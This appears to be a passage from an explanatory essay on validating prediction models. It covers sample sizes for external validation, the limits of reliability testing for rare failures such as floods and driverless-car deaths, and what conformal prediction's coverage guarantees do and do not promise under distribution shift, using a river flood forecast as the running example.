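| AUC | 1 | 0.683 | 0.579 to 0.779 | 1,106 |
| Ratio of observed to expected drains | 1 | 1.44 | 1.00 to 1.89 | 4,139 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 1.13 | 0.52 to 1.85 | 17,397 |

The calibration slope of 1.13 is close to the ideal of 1, but its interval is so wide that the model's risks could be much too extreme or much too moderate. The AUC could be only a little better than guessing, or as good as the 0.766 that the team estimated for the first hospital. The most useful finding is the ratio of observed to predicted risk, which was 1.44. The model predicted an average risk of 5.9%, but 8.5% of patients needed a drain. Because the ratio's interval only just reaches 1.00, this is fairly good evidence that the model underestimates the risk at that hospital. The small test therefore revealed a probable fault, but it couldn't establish how well the model works otherwise.

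Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size. The interval for the calibration slope is 1.33 wide, and a sample of 17,397 patients, about 43 times as large, would narrow it by a factor of about 6.6, to 0.2. The current sample is the 400 patients the second hospital treated in 2025, so at that rate it would need more than 40 years to collect that many. Liang and colleagues call their validation independent but preliminary, and ask for a prospective study at several centers before routine use.

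### Planning the sample size

Liang and colleagues calculated the sample size they needed after collecting the data, but Riley and colleagues recommend calculating it beforehand. Researchers first choose the measures that matter and decide how narrow each confidence interval should be. They then estimate how common the event will be, how well the model will perform and how its predicted probabilities will be distributed. These estimates usually come from the study that developed the model. Each measure requires its own sample size, and the largest is the minimum for the study.

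Testing the COVID-19 model requires 347 patients to estimate the C-statistic, 423 for the ratio of observed to expected events and 949 for the calibration slope, so the study needs 949 patients, about 408 of whom would deteriorate. A stricter target for the slope, an interval 0.2 wide instead of 0.3, would raise the number to 2,137. The chest-drainage model requires far more, 17,397, partly because fewer than 10% of the biopsy patients needed a drain, while 43% of the COVID-19 patients deteriorated.

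These calculations replace older rules of thumb. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, suggested at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Riley and colleagues consider such rules a starting point, because the right number also depends on the model and the setting. They suggest a check that any developer can run, which is to simulate many datasets of the planned size, assuming the model is calibrated, and plot all the calibration curves together to see how much they vary near the probability at which people will act. For the river, that means near 5%.

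A rough calculation for the river shows how the answer depends on the precision required. The logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected floods has a standard error of about

√((1 − φ)/(n × φ)),

where φ is the share of days with a flood and n is the number of independent days. To establish the ratio within a factor of two either way, the town would need about eight floods, or 400 independent days. To match the precision that Riley and colleagues chose for the COVID-19 model, it would need about 310 floods, or 85 winters. The first target is realistic, and meeting it would show whether the model's flood probabilities are roughly right on average. It would not show whether a stated 5% means 5%.

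Questions about the water level itself need less data, because every day provides a measurement. For a model that predicts back pain intensity on a scale of 0 to 100, Riley and colleagues calculated that 184 patients would be enough to measure its average bias, but 886 would be needed to measure how much of the variation in pain it explains.

*A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) replaces the trial-and-error search for the sample size needed to estimate the C-statistic with a direct formula. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) points out that the C-statistic and calibration don't account for the decision a model is meant to support. Net benefit, which weighs correct alarms against false ones, does, so testers who care about a decision should plan their sample size for net benefit too.

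When a sample is very small, holding some of it back for testing may do more harm than good. Steyerberg's *Validation in prediction research* discusses a leukemia study that held back ten patients. Three of them relapsed, and the model separated them perfectly from the other seven. In his simulations with the same numbers, a model with a true C-statistic of 0.7 achieved perfect separation 6% of the time, and one with 0.9 did so in 35% of runs. He calls such a test "merely window-dressing" and would rather develop the model on all the data, then use repeated resampling to estimate how much its performance is overstated.

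His advice makes sense for an exploratory study. Its drawback for a safety decision is that resampling reuses the same few events, so it can't show how the model performs in new conditions. The river model's developers could resample whole storms to make better use of their record, but the record would still contain only two floods.

### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers met this problem long before machine learning. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions, a typical requirement for systems such as aircraft controls. Its average time to failure would be 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see a single failure. Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, reached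 a similar conclusion in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, which describes the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to use reliability-growth models, which extrapolate from how the failure rate drops as programmers fix bugs. In one experiment, the failure rate fell quickly as programmers fixed the first six bugs. But even if the trend had continued perfectly, they would have had to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

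The other shortcut is to run tests faster than real time. This can work for software that handles few inputs. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A computer could run thousands of the river model's daily forecasts in minutes, but the developers also need to know what the river actually did after each set of inputs, and they still have to wait for floods to occur.

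The best-known calculation of this kind concerns driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organization RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing a rate no higher than this takes

3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

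without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars were in fact 20% safer than people, it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it.

The same method is practical for more common events. The fleet would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that the cars cause no more reported injuries than human drivers, a distance it could cover in two months. A town can likewise learn about false warnings within a winter, but it will need years to gather evidence about missed floods.

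### Adding evidence from outside the test

Evaluators always know something about a model before they test it. The river model's developers, for example, may know that the method works on similar rivers. Bayesian inference can combine such knowledge with the test results, but it requires a full probability distribution for the failure rate before the test, which few people can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some value. Many distributions fit that belief, and the method uses the one that leads to the lowest confidence after the test.

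For the river, suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the model catches at least 90% of floods, and wants to know whether it catches at least 80%. The least favorable distribution puts 80% of the probability on a detection rate of exactly 90% and the other 20% just below 80%. After two floods caught out of two, the assessor's confidence is

(0.8 × 0.9²)/(0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.8²) ≈ 0.84.

The two floods raise the assessor's confidence from 80% to 84%. Reaching 95% takes 14 floods without a miss, the same number as with no prior belief. If the assessor wants to show a detection rate of 90%, the confidence never rises above 80%, however many floods the model catches. This is because the least favorable distribution gives the good and bad models detection rates on either side of 90%, so close together that both are almost equally likely to succeed.

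Prior evidence helps a good deal only when it is strong and specific. Caution can increase the amount of testing needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) found that, with 43 recorded deaths and the prior beliefs it assumed, the conservative method required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives. Engineers can sometimes argue that a simple program has no faults, which would make long failure-free operation much more likely. This argument doesn't work for flood forecasting, because even a perfect model will miss some floods by chance.

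The test record also needs to distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that records showing when a safety monitor failed, but not which of these errors it made, can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them conservatively. A log that noted only "six errors in 100 days" for the river model would have the same defect.

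### Simulated floods and fitted tails

If real floods are scarce, developers can simulate them. A hydrological model could generate 1,000 storms, and the forecasting model might give warning of 980 of the resulting floods. The sampling error would then be very small, but the result would describe only the kinds of flood that the simulator can produce. If one real flood in ten comes from an ice jam, which the simulator leaves out, and the forecasting model misses all of those, its true detection rate is

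0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 88%,

which is below the town's standard. Developers can also simulate dangerous cases more often than they occur and reduce their weight afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. This saves computing time but requires them to know how often such cases really occur. Salako and Muhammad cite an argument by Zhao and others that scenario-based tests of driverless cars need a stronger statistical basis, including for claims about how realistic the simulation is. Simulation is at its best when it finds a failure, because the developers can then check whether the same conditions could arise on the real river.

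Extreme-value models take a different approach and extrapolate from moderately large errors to very large ones. Say the river rose more than 0.3 meters above the central forecast on 20 of the 100 days, and the town wants to know how often it will rise more than 1.3 meters above. A standard model for such excesses gives the share that go at least y beyond the threshold as

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out. If σ is 0.2 meters, the share of the 20 errors' successors that would exceed 1.3 meters is 0.1% for ξ = −0.1, 0.7% as ξ approaches 0, and 3.1% for ξ = 0.2. With 20 independent errors, the standard error of ξ is about 0.2, so the data can hardly distinguish between these values even though the answers differ by a factor of about 30. The method also assumes that the largest errors have the same causes as the moderate ones. It is useful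 for extending a long record a little way, and much less so for getting a safety figure from one season.

### Large fleets

Driverless cars have now driven nearly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US areas, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than it would expect from human drivers on the same kinds of roads in the same areas. That is about three such crashes instead of 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

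Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. This fits the earlier calculation. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of showing a lower rate with 95% confidence. The company instead cites a study in which it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

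These are the company's own figures, although the crash counts come from federally required reports, and the company publishes the data for others to check. The figures combine many versions of the software, so they are less direct evidence about the current one. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

Waymo's record shows that very large samples are possible, but also that RAND's warning was sound. The company gathered these miles by carrying passengers, after it had decided on other grounds that the cars were safe enough. A flood forecaster has an advantage because a model can issue forecasts for years without anyone acting on them.

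Towns could also create a fleet of their own by pooling their rivers. Fifty rivers with two floods each would provide 100 floods in a single season. But if each storm floods 20 rivers at once, and the model's successes on those rivers have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of floods is only

100/(1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 10.

Several seasons of pooled records would therefore teach the towns more than another 50 rivers in the path of the same storms.

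## What a mathematical coverage guarantee promises

Developers can use conformal prediction to give the river model "guaranteed 90% coverage", and the proof of that guarantee is sound. A council still has reason to pay for more tests, because the 90% is an average over easy and dangerous days, and it holds only if future days resemble the calibration days in a precise sense. Both limitations matter most during floods.

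### Setting the margin from past errors

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, starts with a finished model and a set of calibration days that played no part in its training. Suppose the developers have 99 such days. To get 90% intervals, they follow the steps that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) set out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook:

1. Forecast the peak for each calibration day and record the size of the error, ignoring its sign.
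2. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 0.9 by 99 + 1 and round up if necessary. The result is 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest error.
4. Add the margin to every new forecast, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

If the 90th smallest error is 0.7 meters and the model forecasts a peak of 2.6 meters tomorrow, the interval runs from 1.9 to 3.3 meters.

To see why this works, imagine adding tomorrow's error, which nobody knows yet, to the list. The interval contains tomorrow's peak exactly when tomorrow's error is among the 90 smallest of the 100. Now suppose the 100 days are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Tomorrow's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so if there are no ties,

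P(peak inside the interval) = 90/100 = 0.90.

With n calibration days and the margin set to the kth smallest error, the coverage probability is k/(n + 1). Because k is rounded up, this probability is at least the target and less than 1/(n + 1) above it.

The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate. A poor model makes large errors on the calibration days and so gets wide intervals, which still contain 90% of the peaks. The proof also doesn't require normal distributions or a large sample, but with only eight calibration days, step 3 requires the ninth smallest of eight errors, which doesn't exist, so the interval has to be infinitely wide. In a safety case, the proof would replace a doubtful claim about the model with a valid argument that has one side claim, exchangeability. The developers would have to defend that claim separately, because the proof assumes it.

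Using the calibration days to choose between two models can also invalidate the guarantee, because it makes the chosen model look better than it is, just as tuning on the test set does.

Developers can vary the margin from day to day by dividing each error by the model's estimate of its uncertainty before sorting, which gives wider intervals when that estimate is higher. They can also calibrate the upper end separately by sorting the signed errors (actual peak minus forecast) and adding the 95th smallest to each forecast. The river then has a 5% probability of rising above the upper end. This version suits the town better because the officer's warnings depend on the upper end.

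### What the 90% averages over

The 90% probability applies across repeated draws of both the calibration days and the test day. The town will draw one calibration set and use the resulting margin all winter. If those 99 days happened to be easy to forecast, the margin will be too small for the whole winter.

For independent days and continuous errors, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the true coverage given one calibration set follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, which is the distribution of the 90th smallest of 99 random numbers between 0 and 1. Its mean is 0.90 and its standard deviation is

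√(0.9 × 0.1/101) ≈ 0.03.

About 46% of calibration sets therefore give true coverage below 90%, and about 6% give less than 85%. The developers can cut the chance of true coverage below 90% to about 2.5% by using the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th, which widens the intervals. With 999 calibration days, the standard deviation of true coverage would fall to 0.01.

This reassuring distribution applies to split conformal prediction. It need not hold for full conformal prediction, an older version that uses all the data for both training and calibration by retraining the model for every possible outcome. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial case in which full conformal prediction meets the 90% guarantee on average, yet its intervals miss every future outcome in nearly one dataset in ten. No sensible developer would build that model, but it shows that a guarantee about average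 coverage still allows complete failure on some datasets.

The guarantee is an average over all days, which is a bigger problem for the town. Even if the developers calibrate the upper end separately, the guarantee allows the river to rise above it on one day in 20. The officer warns whenever the upper end is above the flood level, so a flood is missed only when the river rises above the upper end. Floods came on only one day in 50, so a model could miss them all and still satisfy the guarantee.

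### Coverage on a particular day

When the inputs are continuous, as rainfall is, a forecasting method can guarantee 90% coverage for each possible set of inputs, including tonight's, only by making assumptions about the river or issuing useless intervals.

Suppose a developer claims to have such a method. Suppose also that a second river is identical to the town's except that, on one day in a million, tonight's exact inputs occur and the river peaks at 9 meters. This exact combination of inputs has essentially no chance of recurring on the town's river, so nearly every day with these inputs on the second river has a 9-meter peak. To meet the guarantee there, the method's interval for these inputs must include 9 meters at least 90% of the time. But there is about a 99.99% chance that 99 days of records would look the same for both rivers, so the method must include 9 meters almost as often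 on the town's river. The same argument works for 90 meters, or any other number. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the intervals must be infinitely long at least 90% of the time. A forecaster could do as well without any data by giving an infinitely long interval on nine nights in ten and an empty one on the tenth.

Developers can escape this result by assuming, for instance, that similar rainfall leads to similar errors. Somebody then has to check that.

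Developers can guarantee coverage for a few named groups by sorting the errors in each group separately and taking a margin from each. If 80 of the 99 calibration days were dry and 19 were wet, the margin for wet days is the 18th smallest of the 19 errors, and coverage on wet days is 18/20, or 90%, provided the days are exchangeable. Separate margins would prevent a model from covering 97.5% of dry days but only 60% of wet ones, which an overall guarantee of 90% permits.

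Calibrating each group separately leaves a smaller sample for each. With 19 calibration days, the standard deviation of the true coverage is 6.5 percentage points instead of three. A snowmelt group with fewer than nine days would get infinite intervals, which at least makes the lack of evidence plain. The guarantee for wet days is still an average over all of them, so coverage could be poor when heavy rain falls on frozen ground.

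### Why time order matters

Days in a river record are not exchangeable, because large errors cluster in wet spells and shuffling the days would destroy that pattern. A model that uses yesterday's level as an input also links one day's error to the next. In addition, the day being forecast always comes after the calibration days, so conditions may have changed. If the calibration days run from October to January and the forecast is for a day in March, the snow may be melting when it wasn't on any of the calibration days.

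Despite this, split conformal prediction often works well on time series. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain why. They assume that the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behavior doesn't change over time, and that dependence fades as days get further apart. For a model trained on separate data that uses no earlier days as inputs, they prove that

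coverage ≥ 0.90 − [τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ)],

where β(τ) measures how far the days before a gap of τ days are from being independent of those after it. The bound holds for every τ, so developers can use the one that gives the smallest loss.

Suppose a gap of five days is enough to make the river's errors independent, so that β(5) is zero. Coverage can then fall by at most 5/100, or five percentage points, with 99 calibration days, and by at most half a point with 999. If the model also uses the previous three days as inputs, the limit for 99 days rises to 8/97, or about eight points. An earlier bound on the loss was on the order of √(τ/n), or about 22 points in the first case, ignoring constants and logarithms. Barber and Pananjady also show that some series lose at least a fixed fraction of what their bound allows, so nobody can tighten the bound much without stronger assumptions.

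This largely resolves the concern about wet spells if there are enough calibration days. It doesn't help with snowmelt or a new dam, because the river is not stationary when its behavior changes.

Dependence also makes it harder to check whether the guarantee is holding. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, derive the standard error of the coverage that a tester will observe over m days after calibrating on n days:

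σ × √(1/n + 1/m).

For independent days, σ² is 0.9 × 0.1. With 99 calibration days and 100 test days, the standard error is 4.3 points. This is more than the three points for the test days alone because the margin is itself uncertain. If dependence triples the variance, as assumed for the river earlier, the standard error is 7.4 points, and observed coverage of 84% would be less than one standard error below 90%. Testers can estimate σ by dividing the calibration days into blocks and measuring how much coverage varies between them.

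Zhai and colleagues found that coverage tests often give false alarms when they ignore dependence between observations. In two simulated series, such a test rejected correct coverage 16% and 32% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. For hourly electricity demand in New England, observed coverage was 91.2%. A test that assumed exchangeability rejected the nominal 90%, but their own test did not. Their most extreme simulation had very long memory, meaning that the effects of a shock faded extremely slowly. Even with about a million points each for calibration and testing, the middle 95% of observed coverage values ranged from 84% to 94%. Their theory assumes a stationary series and a model trained on separate data.

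### Weighting the calibration days

If conditions have changed, developers can give more weight to the calibration days that most resemble the days ahead. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of the main types of remedy, alongside updating the stored errors and adjusting the target level.

Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed weighted conformal prediction in 2019 for covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcome does not. Each calibration day gets the weight

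w(x) = (how common inputs x are in use)/(how common they are in the calibration data).

The method divides each day's weight by the total, including tomorrow's weight, to get that day's share. The margin is the smallest error for which the calibration days with errors up to that size have shares adding up to at least 90%.

Suppose wet days made up 20% of days when the developers collected the calibration data but will make up 50% next winter. A wet day then has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and a dry day 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. With 19 wet days, 80 dry days and a wet day tomorrow, the total is

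19 × 2.5 + 80 × 0.625 + 2.5 = 100.

The method can leave out 10% of the total weight. Tomorrow's unknown error accounts for 2.5 of that, which leaves room for three wet days. If the largest errors all occurred on wet days, the margin is the fourth-largest error, whereas the unweighted method would use the tenth-largest.

Weighting by inputs restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the relation between rain and river level has not changed. A new dam would change that relation, and weighting by inputs cannot correct for it. If the calibration data contain no snowmelt days, the ratio for a snowmelt day is infinite and there is nothing to reweight. If tomorrow's share of the total weight exceeds 10%, the interval is infinite, so the method in effect abstains. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded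 distribution shift*, found that the method abstained on average on 85% of the most severely shifted cases.

Developers rarely know the weights and must estimate them. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) consider a population whose subgroups stay the same while their proportions change. They train a second model to estimate which subgroup a new case belongs to, and weight the calibration data accordingly. Their proof requires this second model to be either perfect or suitably calibrated in every setting where it may be used. The guarantee for the forecasts therefore depends on the second model's calibration, which must be tested separately.

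Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues took a more general approach in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022). They allow any kind of change and put a limit on the damage. The developers choose a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration day before seeing the data, usually giving recent days more. As *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) states the result,

coverage ≥ 0.90 − Σ w̃ᵢ × d(Z, Zⁱ), with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(1 + Σ wⱼ).

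Here Z is the whole sequence of days including tomorrow, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with day i and tomorrow swapped. The total variation distance d is the most that any event's probability can differ between the two sequences. If the days are exchangeable, d is zero and weighting does not reduce coverage.

Suppose the operators changed the dam's rules after the first 49 of the 99 calibration days, so that swapping one of those days with tomorrow gives a distance of 0.2, while swapping a later day gives zero. With equal weights, the loss of coverage is at most

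49 × 0.2/100 ≈ 10 points.

If the developers give the older days a weight of 0.1, the limit falls to

4.9 × 0.2/55.9 ≈ 2 points.

In exchange, the calibration data carry only as much information as about 60 equally weighted days.

But nobody knows the distance is 0.2. To estimate how much tomorrow differs from the old days, the developers would need data from tomorrow's conditions, and with enough of it they could recalibrate. The bound is therefore most useful for comparing assumptions. It can also be too pessimistic for an ordinary wet spell because, as Barber and Pananjady point out, swapping days disrupts short-term patterns even when nothing has changed.

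### Adjusting the level as outcomes arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do without assumptions about the data. Their method changes the level of the intervals after each outcome. If αₜ is the miss rate that the method aims for on day t, then

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (0.10 − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the peak fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. A miss makes the next interval wider, and a hit makes it slightly narrower. The step size γ sets how strongly the method reacts. They used 0.005.

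Over T days, starting from α₁ = 0.10, the share of misses differs from 10% by at most

(0.9 + γ)/(γT).

The proof tracks αₜ, which falls by 0.9γ after each miss and rises by 0.1γ after each hit. If αₜ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinite and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. A similar limit applies above one. Because these limits keep αₜ bounded, there must be close to nine hits for every miss in the long run. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the intervals are built but keeps the update rule. The guarantee carries over because it depends on the record of hits and misses and on the intervals widening when αₜ falls.

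With γ = 0.005, coverage over T days can differ from the 90% target by at most 181/T, so the guarantee puts it within five percentage points only after 3,620 days, or about 20 winters. This is a worst case, and coverage usually gets that close sooner. A larger γ shortens this period but makes the intervals vary more from day to day.

Even perfect long-run coverage can fail the town. Take γ = 0.02 and a 50-day cycle of 45 quiet days followed by a five-day storm:

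| Day | Level of the interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Inside |
| 2 to 45 | Falls gradually to 81.2% | Inside every day |
| 46, storm begins | 81.0% | Missed |
| 47 | 82.8% | Missed |
| 48 | 84.6% | Missed |
| 49 | 86.4% | Missed |
| 50 | 88.2% | Missed |
| 51, next cycle begins | 90% | Inside |

Coverage is exactly 90% in every cycle, but the method's intervals miss the outcome on every day of every storm. Each time an interval contains the outcome during the quiet weeks, the method narrows the intervals slightly, so they are narrowest when the storm arrives.

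This example is contrived, and the method has done well on real data. Gibbs and Candès forecast the daily volatility of 12 stocks. During the 2008 financial crisis, a version with a fixed level failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive version's coverage stayed close to 90%. But they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, about two years, so it could easily have been poor for two weeks without changing the average much. The result also depended on dividing each error by the forecast volatility. Without that step, coverage varied much more.

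They also show, under a simplified model of how conditions change, that coverage on a single day will be close to the target on average if the change is slow. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), bounds the error over shorter periods without assuming that model or requiring the size of the change to be known in advance. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate keep the long-run guarantee and, for independent data, let the margin settle at the right value. Small steps work well while the river is stable but slow the response when the river changes.

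An adaptive method needs each outcome before it can adjust. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed outcomes as an open problem, and for the river, delays are most likely during a flood. If the water carries the gauge away on the first night, the method can't detect that its interval missed, so the next night's interval is just as narrow.

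## Testing under changed conditions

Nobody can check in advance whether next winter will resemble the days used to train and calibrate the river model. But testers can see how the model behaves when conditions change by training it on one part of the records and testing it on another part chosen because it differs. The result is useful only if the difference resembles one the town may face, so designing a stress test starts with identifying how the river could change.

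### A wet winter, a new dam and a record storm

A wetter winter would bring more days of heavy rain without altering how the river responds to a given amount. This is covariate shift, and it can spoil a model's average coverage even if the model gets no worse on any particular kind of day. Take the model that covered 97.5% of peaks on dry days and 60% on wet ones, or 90% overall with one wet day in five. If half the days are wet, its coverage falls to

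0.5 × 0.975 + 0.5 × 0.60 ≈ 79%.

The developers could have calculated this from the old records, which contain wet days too.

A new dam would cause a conditional shift because it would change the peak that follows a given amount of rain. The rain readings would look the same, so checking the inputs would not reveal the change, and the first sign of it would be a run of bad forecasts. Whether a change is conditional depends partly on which inputs the model uses. If the developers add the dam's releases as an input, a new release rule will show up in the inputs, but the model will still need examples of how the river responds to it.

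A model has to extrapolate when the rain forecast is higher than any in its records. Suppose the highest forecast in the records is 80 millimeters and tonight's is 110. This is strictly a covariate shift, but the old and new inputs don't overlap, so reweighting the old days can't show how large the errors will be. A program can easily detect the problem, though, by comparing 110 with 80.

Real changes often combine these. A mild January might bring more wet days, rain falling on deep snow for the first time in the records, and thawed ground that absorbs more water than the model accounts for.

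### Equal scores, different behavior

Much of the early work on uncertainty under changed conditions concerned classification. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers' uncertainty estimates on artificially corrupted data. One method they tested was temperature scaling, which makes a network's confidence more or less extreme by a single factor fitted on held-out data. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their finding that temperature scaling works on data like the training data but often fails under even moderate shift.

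In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues described a related problem, which they called underspecification. Training can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data, and developers cannot tell from the score which one will work in use. Suppose that in the river's records, heavy rain always came when the river was already high. One version of the model might learn to rely on the rain and another on the level at 6 p.m. Both would forecast the recorded days equally well. If a cloudburst hits the valley while the river is low, only the first version will produce a warning, and the developers could not have determined from the 100 days which version they had.

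Lehmann and colleagues found a similar divergence among models that interpret satellite and aerial images. They compared 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers from which a simpler model can classify it. Some encoders had been trained on overhead images and others on ordinary photographs. On two datasets where all the encoders received the same color images, the two groups' calibration errors were almost identical on clean images, at 0.023 and 0.024. Under heavy simulated cloud, the errors rose to 0.44 for the encoders trained on overhead images and 0.25 for those trained on ordinary photographs. Across the study, the ranking on clean images was a poor guide to the ranking once corruption reached the third level of severity. Letting the models abstain didn't solve the problem, because their confidence stayed high enough under the heaviest cloud that they answered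 for nearly every image, even though average accuracy fell to 0.15.

These encoders differ in design and training data, so the study does not test underspecification directly. A direct test would keep both the same and vary something arbitrary, such as the random starting values. The river's developers can do this easily by training ten versions of their model and putting them all through the same stress test. If the versions agree on ordinary days but disagree during storms, the ordinary test is not enough to establish how the model will behave in a storm.

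### Holding out the far end of a variable

A random split can't show how a model extrapolates, because the test days cover much the same range as the training days. Testers can instead split the records along a variable with a physical meaning:

1. Choose a variable that drives the outcome and along which future use may leave the records. For the river, forecast rainfall is an obvious choice. The officer must know its value at 6 p.m., because choosing test days by how high the river later rose would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.
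2. Set a threshold before seeing any results, for instance 40 millimeters.
3. Remove every day above the threshold from training, tuning and calibration. Storms should stay whole, so a milder day goes too if it belongs to the same storm as a day above 40 millimeters.
4. Forecast the days above the threshold, along with some unused days below it. The difference between the two results estimates the effect of the change.
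5. Report how the errors grow with distance from the threshold, since an average over 40 to 80 millimeters can hide a failure near 80.

After this test, the developers will retrain the model on all the days, including those with up to 80 millimeters of rain, and the town will use the retrained version. The test shows how this kind of model behaves on this river when rainfall exceeds the range in its training data. To apply the result above 80 millimeters, the developers must assume that the river keeps responding in a similar way. That assumption may fail once the river overflows its banks and spreads across the fields, so a hydrologist should estimate where the response is likely to change.

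### Seven engineering problems

Lawal and colleagues built a systematic test of this kind, with three levels of difficulty. The first level is an ordinary random split. In the second, soft shift, the training and test data cover the same range but in different proportions. On most of the datasets, an example with an average value of the chosen variable had a 50% chance of going into the training data. At one standard deviation above the average the chance was 18%, and at two it was 5%. The third level, hard shift, tests the model on conditions that are nearly or entirely absent from its training data:

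| Quantity to predict | Training data | Test data under hard shift |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of concrete | Specimens up to 28 days old | Older specimens |
| Heating load of a building | Glazing of up to 25% | Glazing of 40% |
| Output of a power plant | The coolest 75% of hours | The hottest 25% |
| Resistance of a yacht's hull | Lower speeds relative to hull length | Higher speeds |
| Wear in a ship's gas turbine | Speeds up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
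| Remaining life of a jet engine | Engines with compressor faults | Engines from a set that also includes fan faults |
| Carbon monoxide, from a cheap sensor | March to November 2004 | December 2004 to April 2005 |

The first five require extrapolation. The last two are conditional shifts, because the sensor readings stay mostly within their old range but relate differently to the quantity being predicted. A new fault changes how an engine's readings relate to its remaining life, and cold weather and aging change how the air sensor responds to the gas.

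The team compared 12 methods for producing 95% intervals and repeated every run five times with different random splits and starting values. It tuned each method using only the training data, as a developer would have to before release. The table shows seven of the methods. NGBoost uses decision trees to fit a normal distribution, and the other tree method, a quantile forest, takes percentiles of the training outcomes in its trees.

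| Method | Random split | Soft shift | Worst subgroup, soft shift | Hard shift | Interval width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with conformal calibration | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Split conformal prediction with trees | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
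| NGBoost | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88, where it answered | 0.36, where it answered |

The first four numeric columns give average coverage over the datasets, and width is a share of the full range of the outcome. On random splits, the conformal methods covered at least 0.946 of outcomes on every dataset, as expected from the theory. Under hard shift, average coverage ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 for the 11 methods that always give an interval. Under soft shift, most methods' coverage was five to ten percentage points lower in their worst subgroup than on average. On three of the datasets, that subgroup was the band of the chosen variable furthest from the training data.

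Lawal and colleagues detected no consistent ranking of the methods under hard shift. With only seven datasets, the comparison had little statistical power, so one method may still be better in general, but a developer can't safely choose the best method from this table. The kind of problem mattered more than the method. Across the 11 methods, coverage averaged 0.46 on the five extrapolation problems and 0.81 on the two conditional shifts. The overall averages therefore depend on the mix of problems, and a study with more conditional shifts would probably have reported smaller losses.

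Smaller losses of coverage can still be hard to predict. Only the air sensor data come from a device left in the field over time. On held-out hours from before December, the four methods that the team tracked monthly covered 93% to 97% of outcomes. From December to March, the Gaussian process covered only 69% to 74% each month. At most 1.6% of the winter readings lay outside the earlier range on any single input, so a check for unusual readings would have found little. A good test result in November would not have shown that coverage would fall in winter.

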